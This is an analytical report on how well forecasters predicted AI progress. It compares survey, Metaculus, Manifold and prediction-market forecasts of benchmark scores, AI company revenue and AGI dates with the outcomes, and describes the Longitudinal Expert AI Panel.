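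Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, but the difference was negligible on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Forecasts were clearly too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench and public concern. The largest benchmark error was 20 points, about half the error on MATH in the first Hypermind contest, even though these forecasters were predicting slightly further ahead.

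Of the benchmarks, Cybench had the least accurate forecast. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents judged that the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey also gave the record as 35%, because Binksmith and colleagues did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and the same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

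Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The benchmark also changed during the year, because a major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks and about a tenth of them use live data from the web. Respondents who forecast low scores often argued that language models are bad at interpreting what is on a screen, but AI systems can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

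The near-perfect forecast for RE-Bench may also be less accurate than it looks. The outcome of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no score, and either might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

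On public concern, respondents expected the share to more than quadruple. Many seem to have picked a small round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to move AI up the list of public concerns. This is the only question on which the group clearly overestimated how important AI is to other people.

### Before and after o3

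OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. Of the 413 forecasters AI Digest later ranked, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, helped AI Digest create the survey. Both groups forecast the same results for the same date, only weeks apart, but the second group had major new evidence. The comparison is therefore close to a natural experiment, although people chose when to answer.

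The evidence was most striking on FrontierMath, where the record rose from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30 points too low, or near 10%, so AI had already passed it before 2025 began. After the announcement, the median was around 10 points too high, or near 50%. The forecasts became much more accurate but went from too low to too high, which is consistent with people having overcorrected.

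Part of that overshoot probably came from a change in measurement. The later group started from 24%, OpenAI's own figure for o3, and expected scores to rise by about 26 points. But the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%. The same rise from 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 45%, only 4 points too high, which suggests that the later group judged the pace of progress quite well.

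The comparison also explains the survey's most impressive result, an overall median of 40% for FrontierMath, which was within a percentage point of the outcome. That median combined forecasts from a smaller group that were far too low with forecasts from a larger group that were somewhat too high. If more people had answered in the first three weeks, the median would have been lower and the survey would have looked worse, even though the forecasters were just as skilled.

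Experts could overreact to o3 as well. In May 2025, the person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by December, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could do most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. In hindsight, the forecaster blamed reading too much into the sudden jump with o3 and assuming that problems become harder for AI in the same order as they do for people. AI systems can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly.

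OpenAI's reported score for o3 may have misled forecasters on SWE-bench Verified. The score was 71.7%, and some respondents took this as the record. But o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one. Binksmith and colleagues reported that the record under those rules was 62% in December 2024. The median forecast of 88% was about 16 points above o3's score, while the actual rise from 62% was about 19 points. Someone who started from 71.7% could therefore have expected slightly too little progress and still forecast too high a score.

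That can't be the whole explanation. Some respondents started from 55%, since the organisers did not update the survey's reference figures until several weeks after it opened, and scores also tend to rise more slowly as they near the maximum. Several respondents argued that scores would saturate quickly because so many companies optimise their models for this benchmark. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%, because flawed questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test and the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. Other people who expected rapid progress also predicted scores that were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges.

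Judging roughly from the rankings, answering after the o3 announcement gave people an advantage in their overall scores, but not an overwhelming one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of AI Futures Project, came 41st overall and 8th among the 138 who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him answered after it, compared with about 27 expected from the sizes of the two groups. Cotra, who came third, answered a week before the announcement.

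### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The three companies' revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. Forecasters may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be much lower for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the yearly total, and the rest were too vague to tell. The survey also supplied past figures for annualised revenue, so anyone who multiplied those by an expected growth rate would have forecast annualised revenue anyway.

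Those past figures were a bigger problem. The survey's total of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, not December. By the end of the year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected growth of about 3.4 times from the figure they had ($16 billion divided by $4.7 billion). Applied to $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $22 billion. The error then splits into two factors:

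$$\frac{30.4}{16} \approx 1.9 \approx \underbrace{1.36}_{\text{old baseline}} \times \underbrace{1.40}_{\text{growth}}$$

The first factor is the outdated baseline (6.4 divided by 4.7). The second is revenue growth, which was about 4.75 times instead of the 3.4 times forecasters expected. In proportional terms, the survey's materials therefore account for roughly half the miss and the forecasters' judgement for the rest.

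Most of the misjudged growth was at Anthropic. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that Anthropic grew from about $1 billion to $9 billion. At the growth rate implied by the median forecast, it would have reached only about $3 billion. OpenAI reached about $20 billion, 3.6 times its level a year earlier and close to what that rate implied. Forecasters who judged the market leader's growth well could still badly underestimate the total, because a much smaller rival was catching up.

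The survey's organisers also put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, who started with a similar estimate. The median forecast for *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) was $17.5 billion in March 2025. By August the estimate had risen to $29.9 billion, which was almost exactly right. Only nine people had made a forecast by March and 13 by August, and by August forecasters had several more months of revenue reports to use.

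### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. The ratings were low, medium, high and critical.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
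| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not resolved |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion, so the question about persuasion had no answer. By then it had rated its Deep Research system medium risk for cybersecurity and o3-mini medium risk for autonomy.

The weapons question was harder to settle. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to call it ambiguous, because the new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI later listed it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. A model could qualify for a high rating either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that novel threats were unlikely, and they seem to have been right, but they didn't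 expect models to give novices much help.

This decision determines whether the group's probabilities look informative. With all three resolved questions, the median probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question, the score improves to 0.14. Three questions would be too few for a firm conclusion even if nobody disputed the answers.

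### Did people who expected AGI soon do better?

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The early group averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks and the later group +0.059, on the ranking's scale of about −6 to 2, where higher was better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

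AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. This is weak evidence for that date, because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. Two people can agree on next year's scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench and disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, if one of them thinks that benchmarks leave out most of what makes people useful.

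Respondents could also add an 80% interval to each forecast, and roughly a third or more of those who answered each question did.

| Question | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |

The average across the five benchmarks is 81%, about as good as it could be. On revenue and public concern, people's intervals were too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who runs a separate public survey of AI forecasts on his website, reported in 2025 that its participants were overconfident. AI Digest's respondents showed no general overconfidence on benchmarks, though those who volunteered an interval may have been more used to thinking about uncertainty. The percentages also describe many people's intervals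 around only seven outcomes. If Anthropic's revenue had turned out differently, more than a hundred people's results on that question would have changed at once.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The organisers replaced several benchmarks on which scores were nearing the maximum with harder or more open-ended measures. These changes make the new survey more informative about 2026 but harder to compare with the old one.

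The launch announcement appeared while the survey was still open, so it contains no median forecasts. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened markets with the same questions and rules, whose odds give some idea of what people expected. The medians below are estimates from odds that traders set during 2026. Traders can respond to news all year, so these medians are not equivalent to forecasts made in January.

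- *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The index combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale, and the record at the start of the year was 154. The market's median was about 174.
- *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The median was about 3.9 months. A shorter doubling time means faster progress, so an outcome below the forecast would be an underestimate of AI.
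- *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* concerns an extra tier of problems, harder than those in the 2025 survey. The median was about 68%.
- *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* asks what share of a set of remote-work projects AI can complete. The median was about 30%.
- *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is about a YouGov poll of Americans. The median was about −14 points, meaning that more people would see AI as mainly harmful than as mainly beneficial. The previous result was −11.

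The doubling-time question uses several models so that one unusual measurement matters less. Whenever a model sets a new record, the organisers take all the record-setting models from the previous twelve months and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. One trader on Manifold calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the seven models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which would have been the answer if METR had not published more results. In November 2026 METR also changed its tasks. The rules allow the organisers to use a new set of tasks if it is a clear successor and equally difficult at each task length, so the final result will depend partly on whether they think METR's new tasks qualify.

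In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169, so it will be at least 5 points too low unless Epoch rescales the index. The market's estimate of about 174 has been closer so far, but it may reflect news from later in the year.

Revenue is the best question for comparing the two years because it was in both surveys. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached about $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye. Leaving out xAI makes little difference, since its revenue was below $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it. The accounting matters more. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, so the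 total depends on how sales are split between the two companies.

Cotra forecast $17 billion for 2025, and her median for 2026 was $110 billion. The August figure was already close to that, so she would be almost exactly right if revenue stayed there until December. But the two companies' revenue had doubled from $55 billion in only about four months. Another doubling by December would bring it to about $210 billion, or 1.9 times her forecast, and make her proportional error slightly larger than the year before. You and Bye caution that the reported dates and amounts are too uncertain to calculate exact growth rates, and the question does not resolve until 31 December 2026.

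A matched panel would need many people who answered in both years. Staff at AI Futures Project said they would forecast again, but a few specialists can't represent the several hundred people who took the first survey. The announcement also reported that the previous group had been about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so new respondents could make the same adjustments as people who had taken part before.

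Respondents in 2026 also had a better starting point for revenue, because the organisers had just settled the December 2025 figure at $30.4 billion. In 2025, respondents had to work from a total that was months out of date. If that old baseline accounted for a factor of 1.36 in the 2025 error, the median forecaster's error could shrink from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4 even if forecasters were no better at judging how fast revenue would grow.

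## Calibration records on prediction platforms and markets

Prediction platforms keep a question open for months or years and let people change their forecasts at any time, whereas surveys and contests collect forecasts within a fixed window. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. It also produces a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records and is then pushed towards 0% or 100% to offset common human biases.

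Prediction markets express forecasts as prices. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. Polymarket explicitly claims that its prices are probabilities, according to a Princeton thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026).

Each question therefore has a series of forecasts, and its score depends on which ones the analyst uses. Suppose a question stays open for three months. The community says 40% for the first month and 80% for the other two, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.36 at opening, still 0.36 a quarter of the way through, and 0.04 at close. Metaculus's own method averages the score over the question's life:

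$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.36) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.04) \approx 0.15$$

Forecasts can reasonably be scored at different points between a question's opening and its close, but the scores measure different things. Only a few people may have forecast at opening, and the answer may be almost public by the close, as it was for Metaculus's last forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Three studies of Metaculus's AI questions used three different methods, so their scores can't be compared as a series.

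### The first count, July 2021

The earliest of the three analyses appeared in July 2021 and sampled the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. This avoided the final weeks, when the outcome is often obvious. Of 259 AI questions, 64 had resolved in a usable form. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, summarises the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that the community expected faster progress than occurred.

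Most of that evidence came from 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 or 18 of them would happen, and 11 did. If those probabilities were accurate and the questions were independent, a result that low would have a probability of about 2.5%, but AI questions are rarely independent.

The Brier score did not reveal this lean because, at 0.203, it was almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from those probabilities. A forecaster who gave every development a 27% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Nobody knew that share in advance, but the comparison suggests that the community was not very good at telling likely developments from unlikely ones.

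On eight of the 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than the community had forecast, and on the other eight it was slower. But only two outcomes fell inside the middle half of the community's distribution, where about eight would be expected from well-calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, such forecasts would get two or fewer about once in 500 times. The forecasters were badly overconfident, often about things that had little to do with AI research. One forecast was far off because Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics processors. Some benchmark scores hardly moved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them.

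Of the 41 questions that asked when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than expected. Those seven alone don't show that the community underestimated the pace of progress, because the 34 questions still open were bound to include the late events. When the analyst counted all 41, the community had given five events at least a 75% chance each of happening by then, and only two of the five had happened.

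The same problem affects yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines. Suppose there are 100 questions, written in 2024, about whether different events will happen by 2030. Forecasters correctly give each event a 30% chance, and ten happen by the end of 2026. The other 90 questions stay open, because none can resolve "no" before 2030. Anyone who scored the resolved questions at that point would see that all ten events had happened, and would conclude that the forecasters' probabilities were far too low.

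*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) names this problem and finds it in Metaculus data. Of 2,018 events with outcomes by August 2024, 35 had not yet reached their scheduled resolution dates. Including such events can make forecasts look better or worse calibrated than they are, according to the paper. AI questions are especially prone to this bias because many are about whether a system will reach some milestone by a distant year, and the bias makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress.

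Questions can also be missing from the record because no one has resolved them. In 2021, the person who wrote many of the AI questions told the analyst that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

### Near chance?

In March 2023 a second analyst reported that Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in the "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 across the whole site. The analyst described the AI forecasts as close to random, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

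Metaculus (2023) replied that May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. Its staff objected that the criticism covered only one of several AI categories. They combined the categories, for a total of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with a range of possible answers.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Range questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
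| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers and dates. It treats a forecast as a set of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible threshold ("will the value be at most 10?", "at most 11?"), and averages their Brier scores. The uninformed baseline spreads its probability evenly over the range.

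Metaculus's main argument was that a Brier score of 0.207 isn't necessarily bad. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) on an event with a true probability of *p*, which is 0.21 when *p* is 30%, and some sets of questions contain many uncertain events. When Metaculus simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming the community's average probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

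This counters the claim that the community knew nothing, but, as Metaculus acknowledged, it doesn't establish that the community was well calibrated. With 64 questions, the data are consistent with both good calibration and a fair amount of miscalibration. The critic's follow-up, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, reports a community score of 0.210 on AI, equivalent to always assigning 54.2% to the outcome that occurred. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.160, equivalent to always assigning 60%.

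The 50% baseline is also a low standard. In the set of questions behind the original criticism, 36.5% resolved "yes". Forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237, though again that rate was known only after the questions resolved.

The community's AI forecasts scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier, and 0.254 a year earlier, which is no better than assigning 50% to every question. Only 13 questions had been open long enough for the one-year score, and they were a different mix from the 46 scored at resolution. On those 13, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. It used forecasts from the same people, so the whole difference came from the formula that combined them. A platform's scores can therefore improve after it changes its formula, even if none of its forecasters has learned anything.

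The formula did not help on range questions, where the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the plain median. According to Metaculus, the community's worst AI forecasts of this kind were already overconfident, and making them more extreme made them worse. The July 2021 count had also shown this overconfidence on numerical questions.

### The AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The AI Progress Tournament that followed offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto, writing for Open Philanthropy, scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

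He used a log score, which compares the probability density a forecast gave to the true value with the density it would have had if probability were spread evenly across the question's range. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread, and higher is better. The tournament's average was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the tournament's forecasts scored below zero, which means they did worse than the even spread.

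The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 doesn't prove that people are worse at forecasting AI than other things. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder, or that they attracted less or poorer effort despite the prizes. The score also depends on how wide a range the question writer sets, because an even spread is easy to beat when the range includes many values that nobody considers plausible.

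Questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts, but every question had at least 25, and adding people beyond that number may help little. Prieto also found no strong evidence that forecasts were worse when questions closed about two years before they resolved than when they closed less than a year before. This is surprising because shorter horizons helped considerably in geopolitical forecasting.

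Taken together, the forecasts had no detectable bias. For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a statistical test found no significant departure from an even spread.

When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the forecasters had tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks but had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but by an amount that chance could explain.

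These results may mean that AI improved faster than expected on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto is wary of this reading because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of which had no graphics processors. Counts of new papers over six months may follow conference deadlines more than the growth of a field. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. By contrast, AI Digest's respondents underestimated a later economic measure, AI companies' revenue in 2025.

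None of the large misses depended on a last-minute paper, unlike the error on MATH in the first Hypermind contest. Forecasts that were too high tended to be far too high. Outcomes below the median fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many outcomes in that higher range as below the 10th percentile.

Prieto also scored an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, which allows the closest thing on any platform to a comparison between rounds. The earlier forecasters averaged 1.766 on continuous questions, far better than the 0.701 average in the later tournament, and showed no sign of bias. But the earlier average rests on 11 questions, and those forecasters were a selected mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. The later tournament was open to a wider group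 and asked about different things. The comparison therefore doesn't show that anyone's forecasting improved or declined.

### Records since 2023

Metaculus said in 2023 that it planned further analyses of its accuracy, but no comparable study of its AI questions seems to have appeared since. A second study is needed to tell whether Metaculus's AI forecasts have improved, because most of the questions scored in 2023 came before forecasters could have reacted to their misses on language models.

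*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares language models with human forecasters, gives the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. This is an overall score, so comparing it with the 0.207 for AI questions doesn't show whether the community's AI forecasts improved. The community's overall score was already about 0.126 in March 2023, when its AI forecasts were being criticized as near chance.

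Manifold, the play-money market, does have a large record on AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* sorted its resolved yes-or-no markets by topic and measured each at three points. It used a skill score, which compares a market's Brier score with what a forecaster would get by always stating the topic's base rate, *b*:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the base rate scores 0.

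| Manifold topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

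AI ranked 42nd of 100 topics by early skill. On this measure, it was harder to forecast than US politics and about as hard as sport. Since 31.8% of the AI markets resolved "yes", the skill scores convert to Brier scores of about 0.18 early on, 0.15 at the midpoint and 0.08 near the end. An analyst could report any of these as "Manifold's accuracy on AI", though the last is less than half the first.

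These figures are unreliable, though. The author kept only markets that lasted at least a week and eventually attracted three traders, which nobody could have known when traders made the early forecasts. After a reader pointed this out, the author agreed and decided to withdraw the post. The results also pool all years, so they can't show a trend, and a skill score doesn't show whether traders expected too much or too little of AI.

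Across all subjects, Manifold's early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average. A good part of the excess probably came from more than 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which succeeded. The average therefore does not show that traders overestimated AI.

### Good calibration overall, and what it leaves out

Kalshi and Polymarket have far more data, but no comparable record for AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025. Le divided Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, but could compare only sports, crypto and politics on Polymarket. He put launches of new technology in "Other", along with celebrity events and memes, and left that group out of the comparison.

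Le's results show why calibration in one field is a poor guide to another. For each field and each time before resolution, he estimated how far prices should move to match the frequency of events. Ignoring any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", the correction multiplies the log odds by a slope *s*:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{s}$$

Here *p* is the market price and *p\** the corrected probability. A slope of 1 means prices need no correction, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. For contracts with more than a month to run, the slope on Kalshi was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment. A price of 70 cents would correspond to a probability of about 81% in politics and 69% in entertainment. Nobody has published the slope for AI, so a 70-cent contract on an AI milestone could correspond to either of these probabilities or to a different one. Le also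 estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is statistical noise, so the published slopes are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

The largest study so far is *The knowability of the future*, a preprint by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026). It covers about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve domains and over horizons from hours to years. It found that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, and that this calibration appears early, while information is still scarce.

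The published version qualifies the preprint's claim about calibration. According to the preprint's abstract, calibration persists "across platforms and domains". The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, says the pattern holds in "many domains" and adds that closer analysis found systematic over- or underestimation in "highly consequential areas". Neither abstract gives a separate result for AI.

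In a pool that large, poor forecasts on one subject can have little effect on overall calibration. If AI made up 1% of the contracts priced at 70%, and only half of those AI events happened while every other subject was perfectly calibrated, the overall frequency would be 69.8%. Errors can also cancel within AI, as Prieto's tournament showed, so a good average across AI questions could hide a persistent underestimate of benchmark scores.

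In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) raises another objection to the enthusiasm for the million-contract study, arguing that the Brier score is a better standard because calibration alone doesn't show whether a market is informative. The July 2021 count gave some reason to doubt that forecasters could tell likely AI milestones from unlikely ones.

### The moving date for AGI

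Metaculus's best-known AI forecast is for when someone will first build and announce a general AI system, or AGI. In 2020, the community's median forecast was about 50 years away. By December 2024 it was 2031. In June 2026 it was February 2033, with about 1,900 forecasters and a middle range from March 2029 to June 2041.

The community's predicted dates have changed, but the question hasn't resolved, so nobody can yet tell whether the newer dates are more accurate. Some of the change may come from newcomers, since anybody can join.

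The date has moved later as well as earlier. The Metaculus community pushed its date back during 2025, as did several prominent individuals, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks a number of forecasters. The community's median moved about two years later in the 18 months from December 2024 to June 2026, so the forecast time to AGI stayed between six and seven years.

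FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because today's forecast should already include any change they expect. The community's forecast fell by almost 40 years between 2020 and 2024. Unless that period brought an unusual run of surprises, this suggests that the community was slow to absorb evidence of faster progress. Even if it was slow, its forecast of 2033 could still be too early or too late.

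On a companion question with an easier standard, about "weakly general" AI, the community's median was about 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to January 2026, as the technology news site The Decoder reported at the time. In June 2026 the question was still open and the median had moved to June 2028. The January 2026 forecast was therefore too early, while the 2020 forecast was probably much too late. This swing is consistent with overcorrection, but it is only one outcome.

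The wording of the questions makes any eventual score harder to interpret. Metaculus's main AGI question requires robotic abilities, which many definitions leave out. Forecasters could therefore be right about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work and still miss the resolution date by years because the robotic requirement had not been met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless describes Metaculus's criteria as less demanding than many common definitions of AGI.

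## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, surveys the same people roughly once a month, and should run for at least three years. The institute designed it to avoid a problem with prediction platforms, whose forecasts can change when people join or leave, even if no user changes their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

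At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch summary. Only 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research.

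For each question, the institute supplies background information, exact rules for resolution and any available past figures. On numerical questions, panelists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Panelists' pay depends partly on accuracy, under scoring rules that reward people most, on average, for stating what they believe.

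The institute drew up lists of about 4,000 experts, and fewer than one in ten joined. It weights the answers so that the panel resembles those lists in observable characteristics, but the weighting made no difference to the main results. Weighting can't correct for unobserved differences. For example, people who already take AI seriously may be more willing to spend most of an hour each month forecasting it.

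The panelists also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' full forecasts and found that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within each person's own forecast and 51% from disagreement between people. A median can therefore miss badly even when many individual panelists are close. Profession explains little of the disagreement. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance.

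### Dropout and changing questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 of the 339 experts answered the second survey in August and September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute calls each survey round a wave. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which took place in spring 2026. This is about two thirds of the 399 on the panel at launch, though some of the others may have missed only one of the two surveys.

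If the people who left were mostly sceptics, the panel's median would rise even if nobody had raised their forecast. A matched panel avoids that error, but its results describe only the people who stayed.

The change of questions between waves is a bigger obstacle. The first three waves covered general AI progress, science, and the adoption of AI. Later waves covered AI research and development, security, the economy, robotics, timelines, risks and benefits. Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat questions only from the second year onwards, so most questions have so far produced one set of forecasts. If the panel does better on robotics in one wave than on programming in another, the robotics questions may have been easier.

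Some questions are also conditional on how fast AI progresses. For Wave 9, panelists forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Only the forecast for the scenario that comes true can be scored, and the FBI should have a figure for 2026 years before anyone can say which scenario that is.

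Wave 9 also showed how much a question's exact wording matters. The median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. A panelist who expected governments to step in that summer will therefore get no credit in the scoring for being nearly right.

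### Forecasts with early outcomes

Several of the panel's near-term forecasts have either resolved or can only become less accurate. The table shows their status as of early December 2026. Questions about the end of 2026 and later are still open.

| Survey | Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
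| 2025 | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |
| November to December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, and 53% by a later account |
| April to May 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | At least 3.1 hours by 8 May |

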